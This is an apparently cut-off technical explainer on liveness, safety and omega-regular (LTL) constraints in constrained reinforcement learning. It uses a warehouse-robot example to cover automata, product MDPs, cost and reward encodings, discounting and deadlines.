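# Liveness and Omega-Regular Constraints in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

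## What is a temporal constraint on a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must respect along the way. A temporal constraint is a requirement on the whole course of the agent's behaviour, for example that certain events happen in a given order or keep happening. Researchers mostly write these constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language from program verification, and then translate the formula into a small automaton that a learning algorithm can track.

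Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for every delivery. It must never enter the stairwell, it must eventually file a report, and it must keep returning to its charger forever. Only the stairwell rule can be broken at a definite moment, because however long the robot has put off filing the report or returning to the charger, it could still do so later.

### Decision processes, policies and rewards

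The usual model of such a robot is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability does not depend on anything before s, and the learner does not know it at first. For temporal rules, the model also needs a labelling function, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "charger" or "stairs". A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions.

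This example starts with four places: a charger, an aisle, a loading dock and the stairwell. From the charger, the robot can stay put or drive to the aisle. From the aisle, it can return to the charger or head for the dock by the corridor or the shortcut. The corridor is safe but slow, because each step gets the robot to the dock with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the aisle. The shortcut crosses the stairwell landing and ends at the dock with probability 0.9 and at the bottom of the stairs with probability 0.1. At the dock, the robot unloads, earns its reward of 1, and returns to the aisle. If it falls, a worker carries it back to the aisle.

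A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can depend on the entire history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy summarises the history using finitely many values, such as one bit recording whether the agent has charged since the last delivery. Either kind can be deterministic or randomised, where a randomised policy assigns probabilities to actions. Under a mixture policy, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run.

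Choosing a policy at random once, at the start, can achieve results that randomising in the same way at every step cannot. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give an example where the agent should leave its starting state with total probability exactly 0.2. No stationary policy can do this, because an agent with any positive probability of leaving at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, and otherwise it stays forever. The agent can meet the target by choosing at the start between "always go", with probability 0.2, and "always stay", with probability 0.8.

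Rewards over an infinite run are commonly combined in two ways. The discounted reward is E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away counts for about 0.35 as much as an immediate one. The average reward is the limit of (1/T) · E[r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] as T grows, which here is the long-run number of deliveries per step. Deliveries made in any finite number of initial steps do not affect this limit.

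A constrained MDP adds a second signal, a cost c, and a limit β on it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, and newer work such as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still starts from it. It is attractive because costs have the same form as rewards, so a weighted sum of the two is also an ordinary reward. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formulation for rules in temporal logic and combines several costs into one weighted sum (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used training algorithm).

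For the stairwell, c would be 1 on each step the robot spends there. The discounted cost still captures the requirement only loosely, because with γ = 0.9, a fall at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to it. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That cap is hard to enforce directly, and some researchers instead limit the expected number of visits, which is never smaller than the probability. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, object to this whole family of constraints because it is difficult to work out which threshold guarantees that the agent never visits an unsafe state, or always visits a desired one.

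### Five rules as formulas

LTL avoids the threshold by stating the rule itself. Its formulas combine labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. "Eventually", F φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always", G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. For the robot:

- G ¬stairs: it never enters the stairwell.
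- F report: it files the report sooner or later.
- G F charger: at every moment another visit to the charger lies ahead, so the robot visits infinitely often.
- F G charger: from some moment on it sits on the charger for good.
- ¬charger U report: it files the report, and does not touch the charger before then.

The order of G and F matters. A robot that parks forever satisfies both the third and fourth formulas, while one that keeps working and recharging satisfies only the third. G F charger also sets no limit on the time between visits, so a robot that doubles the gap each time satisfies it, even though a real battery would eventually run out between visits.

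### Automata, and the trouble with guessing

Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that changes state with each label in the run and accepts the run if it passes through its accepting states infinitely often. (Some authors mark transitions as accepting instead of states, which makes no difference here.) The properties that Büchi automata can recognise are called omega-regular, and they form a slightly larger class than the properties LTL can express.

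Deterministic Büchi automata, which have one successor for each state and label, cannot recognise every omega-regular language. A standard counterexample is F G charger. Nondeterministic Büchi automata can recognise them all, but they accept a run if some sequence of choices works, and the right choice may depend on future labels. A robot in an MDP has to make each choice before it knows the next random outcome.

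*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but must guess the next letter at each step. If fair coin flips generate the letters, the true probability of acceptance is 1, because every sequence is accepted, but the probability that the automaton guesses every letter correctly is 0. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance achievable by making such choices step by step, without seeing the future, equals the true one.

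The usual remedy is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), whose states are divided into an initial part and a final part. The final part contains all the accepting states, and once the automaton enters that part, it behaves deterministically and never leaves. In the common version, the only nondeterministic choice is when to take a jump transition into the final part and which state to jump to. A jump transition consumes no label.

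Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, work through the automaton for "eventually reach a zone and stay there". For a charging zone, the formula is F G charger and the automaton has three states. It stays in state 0, whatever the robot does, until the policy chooses to jump to state 1, the accepting state. The policy can make this jump at any step. The automaton then stays in state 1 as long as the robot is on the charger. If the robot steps off, the automaton moves to state 2 and can never leave it. Jumping therefore amounts to predicting that the robot will never leave the charger again. The policy can wait to jump until the robot is in a position to make that prediction true, and waiting does not reduce the probability of satisfying the formula.

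*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) points out that an LDBA can fail to be good for MDPs even if it is deterministic both before and after the jump, though the usual translations from LTL produce automata that work. An LDBA can also make learning harder because, as Hahn and colleagues note, it may offer a great many jumps and the agent cannot undo a wrong one.

### Building the product

The remaining step is to run the automaton alongside the robot. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most reinforcement learning for LTL still does this by learning a policy on the product MDP, whose states pair an environment state with an automaton state.

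A deterministic automaton with three states can track the constraint "return to the charger forever and never enter the stairwell", or G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs. In state 1, the accepting state, the robot is at the charger and has never entered the stairwell. In state 0, it is somewhere else and has never entered the stairwell. State 2 is a sink that the automaton enters when the robot enters the stairwell. Whenever the robot moves, the label of the new place updates the automaton. Four places and three automaton states make twelve pairs, but a robot that starts at the charger can reach only seven of them.

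| Product state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| (charger, 1), accepting | itself by staying; (aisle, 0) |
| (aisle, 0) | (charger, 1); by the corridor (dock, 0) or (aisle, 0), each with probability 0.5; by the shortcut (dock, 0) with 0.9 or (stairwell, 2) with 0.1 |
| (dock, 0) | (aisle, 0) |
| (stairwell, 2) | (aisle, 2) |
| (aisle, 2) | (charger, 2), (dock, 2), (aisle, 2) or (stairwell, 2), with the same odds as from (aisle, 0) |
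| (charger, 2) | itself by staying; (aisle, 2) |
| (dock, 2) | (aisle, 2) |

The aisle now appears twice, once for a robot that has never fallen and once for a robot that has fallen. The current product state therefore holds all the history the rule needs, and the rule becomes "visit (charger, 1) infinitely often". *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) uses the fact that a stationary policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original MDP, with the automaton as the memory.

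If the automaton has jumps, each one becomes an extra action in the product that leaves the environment's state unchanged. The jump still takes a time step in the product, so it would discount all later rewards by one step too many. Kalagarla and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rewards after the jump by γ.

### End components

Whether a run satisfies the rule depends on which end component it settles in. An end component is a set of states, with a set of allowed actions for each state, such that no allowed action can lead outside the set and the robot can get from any state in the set to any other. For a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state.

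In the warehouse, the three product states with a clean record form an accepting end component if the shortcut is not an allowed action. The charger by itself, with only "stay" allowed, forms another accepting one, in which the robot obeys both rules but delivers nothing. The aisle and the dock, connected by the corridor, form a non-accepting end component inside the first. The four states whose names end in 2 form an end component that has no accepting state and that the robot can never leave.

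*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) relies on a classical theorem with two parts. First, a robot inside an end component can stay there forever and visit every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, by choosing at random among the component's allowed actions. So once the robot reaches an accepting end component, it can satisfy the rule with probability 1. Second, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1, because an action taken infinitely often produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. A run that satisfies the rule must then settle in an accepting end component. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

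This equality applies only to the best policy. A robot that shuttles forever between the aisle and the dock through the corridor never leaves the large accepting component, but it still breaks the charger rule.

### Three forms of the constraint

So far the robot can satisfy its constraint with certainty. That changes if the office where it files its report is on the far side of the landing, with the same 0.1 risk of a fall on the way there and a safe way back. The full constraint becomes G ¬stairs ∧ F report ∧ G F charger, and no policy satisfies it with probability above 0.9. What the robot should do then depends on which of three problems its designers posed.

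One is to satisfy the constraint with the highest achievable probability, and to use reward or cost only to choose among the policies that achieve it. The robot accepts the 0.1 risk for the report and, while its record is clean, never takes the shortcut for a delivery. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) studies this form, with a cost that combines the cost incurred before the agent settles down and its average cost afterwards. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) likewise optimises a scalar reward while aiming for near-optimal satisfaction probability. The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Voloshin and colleagues maximise only the satisfaction probability, with no separate reward.

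Another form requires the policy to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. Kalagarla and colleagues impose this requirement while maximising expected discounted reward, as do Zeitler and colleagues. No policy meets it when the office is across the landing, and Kalagarla and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur. When some policy does meet it, this form allows the same policies as the first, though there may be no best policy among them.

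The last form requires a satisfaction probability of at least p. With p = 0.8, the robot can take some risk. Filing the report and making one delivery by the shortcut leaves a satisfaction probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A second shortcut would lower it to 0.729, so the robot may take that one with probability at most about 0.12. Wagner and colleagues study this form for recurrence. Their motivating example, which is close to the warehouse, is an agent that repeatedly services a set of locations while guaranteeing a minimum probability of returning to its charging station infinitely often. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study it for co-safe LTL, the fragment in which a finite stretch of the run is enough to establish satisfaction. In both works the agent maximises the probability of a second temporal property rather than a sum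 of rewards, so neither covers a robot rewarded for each delivery.

Thresholds can also make both memory and randomness necessary in a policy. In an example from Xuan and Wang, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. It must reach a constraint target with probability at least 0.9 while maximizing its probability of reaching a goal. From the first state it can reach both with certainty, but only if it remembers whether it has already visited the constraint target, because it cannot leave the goal. From the second state it can reach only one of them, and it must choose the constraint target with probability 0.8 to meet the threshold. It then reaches the goal with overall probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and no policy that lacks either memory or randomness does as well.

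## Why do only safety rules produce a visible violation?

A designer or learning algorithm can observe only a finite part of the robot's run, which is enough to determine whether the run satisfies some rules but not others. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite sequence of labels a bad prefix for a rule if every infinite continuation breaks the rule, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it. The continuations include every infinite sequence of labels, even those that no robot could produce in this warehouse.

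A safety property is a rule for which every violating run has a bad prefix. A co-safety property is one for which every satisfying run has a good prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefix at all, so a run that has gone wrong for any finite time could still come right. The robot's five rules fall out as follows:

| Rule | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬stairs | any that include the stairwell | none | safety |
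| F report | none | any that include a report | co-safety and liveness |
| G F charger | none | none | liveness |
| F G charger | none | none | liveness |
| ¬charger U report | any with a visit to the charger before a report | any with a report and no earlier visit to the charger | co-safety |

The last rule is neither safety nor liveness. A robot that charges too early breaks it at a definite moment, but one that never charges and never reports also breaks it, without there being any moment when the violation happens. So rules outside the safety class can have some visible violations, but safety rules are the only ones whose violations are all visible.

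The definition of liveness comes from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which made precise Leslie Lamport's earlier idea that safety means a "bad thing" never happens and liveness means a "good thing" eventually does. They point out that a bad thing has to happen at an identifiable point, while a good thing can be an infinite collection of events, such as endless returns to a charger. They also argue that no definition of liveness could be looser than theirs, because if some finite run could not be extended to satisfy a rule, that run would itself be a bad thing, and the rule would be partly a safety rule.

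In a series of robots, the first files its report at step 1, the second at step 2, the third at step 3, and so on. All of them satisfy F report. A robot that never files breaks the rule, but each robot in the series matches its behavior for longer than the one before. Runs that satisfy a safety rule can't match a violating run for longer and longer in this way, because the violating run has a bad prefix, and any run that matches it for long enough has the same bad prefix.

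### Splitting a rule into two parts

Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove it for a rule P, let S contain every run that has no bad prefix for P, and let L contain every run that either satisfies P or lies outside S. S is a safety property, and a run belongs to both S and L exactly when it satisfies P. L is a liveness property because every finite run has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the finite run is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside S and therefore in L. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a different proof, checked by computer.

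Alpern and Schneider split "a until b" into a safety part, that a does not fail before b happens, and a liveness part, that b eventually happens. The robot's rule ¬charger U report therefore splits into "do not touch the charger before reporting" and F report ("eventually report"). If the robot never touches the charger and never reports, it satisfies the safety part but violates the liveness part.

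The safety and liveness parts of an omega-regular rule are themselves omega-regular, so finite automata can track both. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, show this by building an automaton for each part. They first delete every state from which the original automaton cannot reach an accepting state. To get the safety part, they make all the remaining states accepting, so that the automaton rejects a run only when it has no transition for the next label. If the automaton is deterministic, they get the liveness part by keeping the original accepting states and sending every missing transition to a new accepting state that the automaton never leaves.

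For the three-state automaton for G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs, the construction deletes the sink and gives G ¬stairs as the safety part. The liveness part is "visit the charger infinitely often, or enter the stairwell at some point". It allows runs that enter the stairwell, but the safety part excludes them. The split is not unique, because G F charger alone would work equally well as the liveness part.

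Liveness rules can also conflict even though none of them has a bad prefix. For example, no run satisfies both F G charger and F G ¬charger. Alpern and Schneider prove that if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. This holds for G ¬stairs and even for properties that no run can satisfy. A designer who adds liveness constraints one at a time therefore has to check the whole conjunction.

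### "Infinitely often" and "eventually always"

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts rules by how often a condition on the run so far must hold. For example, the condition could be "the run so far ends at the charger". If it must hold at every step, the rule is a safety property (G charger). If it must hold at least once, the rule is a guarantee property, the paper's name for co-safety (F charger). If it must hold infinitely many times, the rule is a recurrence property (G F charger), and if it must hold at all but finitely many steps, a persistence property (F G charger). The remaining two classes are obligation properties, which are Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, and reactivity properties, which are Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties.

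The recurrence and persistence classes each contain all safety, guarantee and obligation properties, and their intersection is exactly the obligation class. Even G ¬stairs is a recurrence property, because a robot never enters the stairwell if and only if, at infinitely many steps, it has not yet entered. Some recurrence properties therefore have bad prefixes. The formulas G F charger and F G charger have neither bad nor good prefixes, because after any finite run, staying on the charger forever satisfies both formulas and staying in the aisle forever violates both.

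Manna and Pnueli show that a rule in any of the hierarchy's non-safety classes is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property from that same class. A recurrence constraint that includes a safety requirement can therefore be handled as a safety constraint plus a liveness constraint that is also a recurrence constraint.

Runtime verification is the study of programs, called monitors, that watch a running system and report on it. A monitor gives one of three verdicts on the run so far: true, false or inconclusive. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, introduced this scheme for temporal logic. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict of true or false. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. G F charger and F G charger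 are not, because the verdict would stay inconclusive forever on every run.

Researchers differ on how strictly to define a monitorable rule. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions, the weakest of which requires only that at least one finite run be enough to determine whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Neither G F charger nor "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" meets even this definition. They also show that a conjunction of infinitely many monitorable rules may not be monitorable. "Visit the charger at least i times" is monitorable for every number i, but the conjunction of these rules over all i is "visit the charger infinitely often", which is not.

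A monitor can miss violations of a monitorable rule. The combined rule G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs is monitorable under Bollig's definition because any run so far could continue into the stairwell, where the monitor would return "false". But if a robot permanently stops returning to its charger and stays away from the stairs, it breaks the rule and the monitor never reports it.

### Turning a safety rule into a cost

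Bad prefixes are what let designers turn a safety rule into a cost. Kupferman and Vardi reduce the checking of a safety property to a question about reachability: run the system alongside an automaton that recognises bad prefixes, and check that the automaton never reaches an accepting state. In the product MDP from the previous section, that corresponds to never entering the rejecting sink. (The automaton can be large. One that catches every bad prefix may be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.)

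Now charge the robot 1 when it first enters the sink and 0 at every other step. It can never leave the sink, so it pays at most once. The total cost of a run is 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and therefore

E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = Pr(the run breaks the rule).

Limiting this expected cost to β therefore limits the probability of a violation to β, so "satisfy the rule with probability at least p" becomes β = 1 − p. If the robot takes the shortcut three times, its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271, which is its probability of falling at least once. Counting every fall would give 0.3. Because only the first fall counts, the constraint gives a robot that has already fallen no further reason to avoid the stairs. This matches the formula, which stays violated after one fall, but it may not be what the designer wanted.

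No such cost exists for any other kind of rule. Suppose the robot pays some non-negative amount at each step, depending on the run so far, and pays nothing at all on runs that satisfy the rule. If a violating run costs anything, it has already cost something after finitely many steps. No continuation of that finite part can satisfy the rule, because satisfying runs are free, so the finite part is a bad prefix. A cost that falls on every violation and on nothing else therefore requires every violation to have a bad prefix, which is the definition of safety. For G F charger, any cost must either charge some robots that obey the rule or miss some that break it. (Co-safety rules at least have a definite moment of success, at which a designer can pay a reward, and a deadline gives "eventually" a definite moment of failure.)

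Discounting shrinks this cost for late falls, as it did the earlier cost for each step in the stairwell. A first violation at step T adds a cost of γᵀ instead of 1, which is only about 0.05 at step 300 with γ = 0.99. A robot that is certain to fall at step 300 then looks safer than one with a 10% chance of falling immediately and no risk afterwards, and it would satisfy a limit of β = 0.05. Discounting also rewards delay, since the same risk adds less to the expected cost if the robot takes it later.

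The discounted cost is never more than the violation probability, so a low cost does not guarantee a low probability. If the discounted cost is at most β, the probability of a violation by step H is at most β/γᴴ. For β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.2 at step 300, and from about step 460 onwards it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. But if the discounted cost is exactly zero, the robot breaks the rule with probability zero for any positive discount factor.

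### When the environment makes a liveness rule impossible

A liveness rule can still become impossible to satisfy at a definite moment in a particular environment. Suppose that nobody carries the robot back after a fall, and it stays at the bottom of the stairs forever. The fall is not a bad prefix for G F charger, because some sequences that begin with it go on to visit the charger infinitely often. But no policy can produce such a sequence in this building. In the product MDP, this happens when the robot enters a state from which the maximum probability of satisfying the rule is zero, so no accepting end component is reachable.

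Someone who knows which transitions are possible can compute these states in advance, without knowing the exact probabilities, and assign a cost of 1 the first time the agent enters any of them. This cost is sound because its expected value never exceeds the violation probability, and the two are equal for a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the rule. It is incomplete because it misses some violations. A robot that makes charging impossible incurs the cost, but one that idles in the aisle forever breaks the rule without incurring it.

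*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2026) similarly uses a known transition graph to block actions after which a trained policy could no longer satisfy its rule. The aim is to stay in states from which some policy satisfies the rule on every run, or at least with probability 1. Outside those states, a policy may still satisfy the rule with lower probability. For example, if the robot has to cross the risky landing to file its report, it starts outside them but can still satisfy its rule with probability 0.9.

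A learner does not have the transition graph. If the robot has spent 10,000 steps at the bottom of the stairs, there may be no way out, or there may be one that opens with probability one in a million at each step. In the second case the robot would still see no exit in 99% of such trials. The stairwell rule needs no such knowledge, because the label "stairs" is enough to show that the robot has broken it. (Seeing a violation is not the same as being able to avoid the next one, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that even safety rules of this kind lack guarantees from a finite amount of data.)

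For some liveness rules, past behavior can never cause a violation. A property is an absolute liveness property if at least one run satisfies it and putting any finite run before a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. Alpern and Schneider credit this definition to A. P. Sistla. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues give an equivalent test for formulas: a satisfiable formula φ expresses absolute liveness if φ and F φ mean the same thing. F report, G F charger and F G charger all pass this test.

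"Every request eventually leads to a delivery" is a liveness property but not an absolute liveness property. A run with no requests and no deliveries satisfies it, but adding a single request at the start of that run violates it. Alpern and Schneider considered defining liveness as absolute liveness, but rejected that definition because it excludes properties like this one.

Absolute liveness makes the most difference in a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The original warehouse is a communicating MDP because a worker fetches the robot from the stairs. Kazemi and colleagues observe that the best policy there satisfies an absolute liveness rule with probability either 0 or 1. If the robot has any chance of success, it can go back after a failed attempt and try again, and the failed attempt only adds a finite run before the successful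 one. So when the rule is achievable, the robot can never reach a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. A cost for entering such states would always be zero, whether or not the robot ever went back to its charger.

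## How can "eventually" be turned into a reward or a cost?

A robot satisfies a co-safety rule at a definite moment, so a designer can pay it at that moment. Take the rule ¬stairs U dock, which means "reach the dock without falling on the way". Its automaton waits in one state until the robot either reaches the dock, which leads to an accepting sink, or falls, which leads to a rejecting sink. Now pay the robot 1 when the automaton first accepts and 0 at every other step. As with the cost for safety rules, the expected total is a probability:

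E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = Pr(the run satisfies the rule).

The constraint "satisfy the rule with probability at least p" becomes a requirement that this expected total be at least p. The total is computed from a second signal, separate from the reward for deliveries.

The designer has to attach the reward to the automaton's transitions, because rewards attached to environment states can fail. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. A reckless action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. A careful action reaches the goal without entering a bad state, except that with probability q the agent gets stuck in one forever. The careful action is better for every q below 1, since the reckless one never succeeds. Suppose the designer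 gives a reward of 1 at the goal and a fixed penalty for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. For q = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the careful action optimal. For q = 0.3, no penalty does, because a stuck agent receives the penalty at every step, so increasing it lowers the value of the careful action more than that of the reckless one. In the product of the environment and the automaton, the reckless action earns no reward, and the careful action has a positive expected reward for every q below 1.

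Without discounting, delay does not reduce the robot's reward. From the charger, the robot can satisfy the rule with probability 1 by driving to the aisle and using the corridor, whether it leaves now or waits one step first. Driving and staying therefore have the same value, so an algorithm that picks any action of highest value may pick "stay" every time, in which case the robot never reaches the dock.

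### What discounting does to the payment

Discounting breaks that tie. If T is the step at which the automaton first accepts, a successful run earns γᵀ, and the value of a policy is

V = E[γᵀ · 1(success)] = Pr(success) · E[γᵀ | success].

The second factor depends on speed and can reverse the ranking of two policies. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to succeed at step 100 scores about 0.37. A policy that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never succeeds, scores about 0.45. Raising γ to 0.993 puts these two in the right order, but even with γ = 0.999, the second policy scores higher than one that is certain to succeed but does so after about step 700.

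Discounting can also reverse the ranking of the two routes in the warehouse. From the aisle, the corridor leads to the dock with probability 1 and takes two steps on average, while the shortcut takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9. Their discounted values are 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ) and 0.9γ, so the shortcut scores higher whenever γ is below 8/9. At γ = 0.8, the robot takes the shortcut, which saves one step on average but carries a 10% risk of falling.

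Requiring V ≥ 0.8 is therefore a poor substitute for requiring a satisfaction probability of at least 0.8. The constraint is sound, because V never exceeds the probability of success, but it is much too strict. With γ = 0.99, no policy that needs more than 22 steps can meet it, even if success is certain. (Discounting the safety cost made that constraint too lax instead.) Lowering the threshold to 0.36 would admit a policy that is certain to succeed at step 100, but it would also admit one that succeeds almost immediately with probability 0.37.

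The same constraint can be written as a cost, which matters for formulations that don't allow negative costs, such as the one in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The robot incurs a cost of 1 − γ at each step until the automaton accepts. The discounted total is 1 − γᵀ for a run that succeeds after T steps and 1 for a run that never succeeds, so limiting the expected cost to 1 − p is equivalent to requiring V ≥ p. Any nonnegative cost that penalizes every violation must also penalize some successful runs, as this one does, because "eventually" is not a safety rule.

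A bound on the time to success repairs the threshold. Since γᵀ is at least 1 − (1 − γ)T,

Pr(success) − V ≤ (1 − γ) · E[T · 1(success)].

Suppose the expectation on the right is at most m for every policy under consideration. The constraint V ≥ p − (1 − γ)m then admits every policy that succeeds with probability at least p, and none that succeeds with probability below p − (1 − γ)m. For m = 100, the slack (1 − γ)m is 0.05 when γ = 0.9995, but it is 1 when γ = 0.99, which makes the constraint useless.

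Wagner and colleagues use the transient time B in their analysis. It is the longest expected time before a run settles into the states it will keep visiting, taken over all starting states and all deterministic stationary policies on the product. B can serve as m for these policies and mixtures of them. It depends on the transition probabilities, so a learner that does not know them must also assume a bound on B.

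### Paying forever

Another way to remove the effect of T is to give a reward of 1 at every step after acceptance and take the long-run average. If a run succeeds at step 100, its average reward is about 0.9 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 after 100,000, and it approaches 1 as the run continues. A run that never succeeds has an average of 0. The expected average reward therefore equals the probability of success exactly.

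Wagner and colleagues use this equality to turn constrained reachability into a constrained average-reward problem, for which learning algorithms already exist. The conversion requires a target that the agent can never leave. The automaton's accepting sink meets this requirement, but the dock does not, because the robot drives away after unloading. The drawback is that success at step 10 and success at step 10 million earn the same average reward.

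The discounted reward is closely related. If a run succeeds at step T and the robot receives a reward of 1 − γ at every step from then on, the discounted rewards sum to exactly γᵀ.

A designer may also want to discount the reward for deliveries but not the probability in the constraint, which complicates planning. Planners often use an occupancy measure, which lists the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. One measure is enough for a co-safe rule combined with an undiscounted total cost, but discounted rewards require a second measure that discounts the visits. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore compute both measures and use binary variables to ensure that they describe the same policy.

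### Deadlines

A deadline replaces "eventually" with "within k steps". If the robot has not reached the dock after k steps, it has permanently broken the new rule, so the rule is now a safety property as well as a co-safety property. The designer can therefore use the cost for safety rules, which is 1 when the robot falls or misses the deadline, whichever comes first. This cost needs no discounting, because nothing after step k affects the result.

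With a deadline, the best action depends on the time left. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent in the same place can explore at the start of an episode but must head for its target near the end. In the warehouse, a robot in the aisle does best to try the corridor until one step is left, then take the shortcut. With k steps left, it reaches the dock in time with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.9 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 2 and above 0.99 for k = 5.

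If k is too short, the deadline makes the robot take a risk that the original rule did not require. Without a deadline, the robot never needs the shortcut, because the corridor always leads to the dock eventually. With k = 1, it takes the shortcut every time and falls one time in ten, because under the new rule arriving late is no better than falling. From the charger, no policy can meet a one-step deadline.

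If k is too large, the rule remains almost open-ended. With k = 10,000, the robot could sit on the charger for 9,980 steps and still reach the dock in time with probability above 0.999999. If it never set off, the violation would be detectable only at step 10,000. The learner would also have to track up to 10,000 clock values for each place.

Aksaray and colleagues measured this growth for a simulated drone on a grid of 64 cells. The drone had to pick up a package, deliver it and return to base, with a time window for each leg, and it earned reward for monitoring certain cells. The product had 154 states whatever the window length. Adding the clock raised this to 9,548 states for 20-step windows, 14,168 for 30-step windows and 18,788 for 40-step windows. The drone also earned less reward when the windows were shorter, about 2.5 per step with 20-step windows compared with 4.8 with 40-step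 windows.

Aksaray and colleagues can enforce the constraint from the first episode. They assume that the intended move happens with probability at least 1 − ε, and that any other outcome sets the drone back by at most one step. If the drone is d steps from finishing and has k steps left, it can still finish after as many as (k − d)/2 failed moves, rounded down. The binomial distribution then gives a lower bound on its chance of finishing in time. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.73 with three steps left and 0.92 with five. The algorithm removes any action whose worst outcome would push the bound below the required probability. If no action remains, the drone heads straight for its target. When the required probability was 0.7, the drone completed its task in 85% of 400,000 training episodes, compared with 36% for ordinary Q-learning with rewards only for completing the task.

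*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) avoids the enlarged state space. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between a policy aimed only at satisfying the constraint and one aimed only at maximizing reward. The algorithm sets the odds using a conservative estimate of how often the first policy satisfies the constraint in time.

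Deadlines work less well for rules about the long run. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note that with a fixed horizon and a version of LTL for finite runs, G F charger and F G charger both mean that the robot is at the charger on the last step.

### Discounting inside the formula

Two logics keep the shape of the formula and change what its operators mean. Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires with probability μ at each step. F_μ report holds if the robot reports before the operator expires, and G_μ ¬stairs holds if the robot stays off the stairs until its operator expires. The score of a run is the probability, over these random expiry times, that it satisfies the formula. Because the chance of expiry is the same at every step, the state does not need to record how much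 time has passed.

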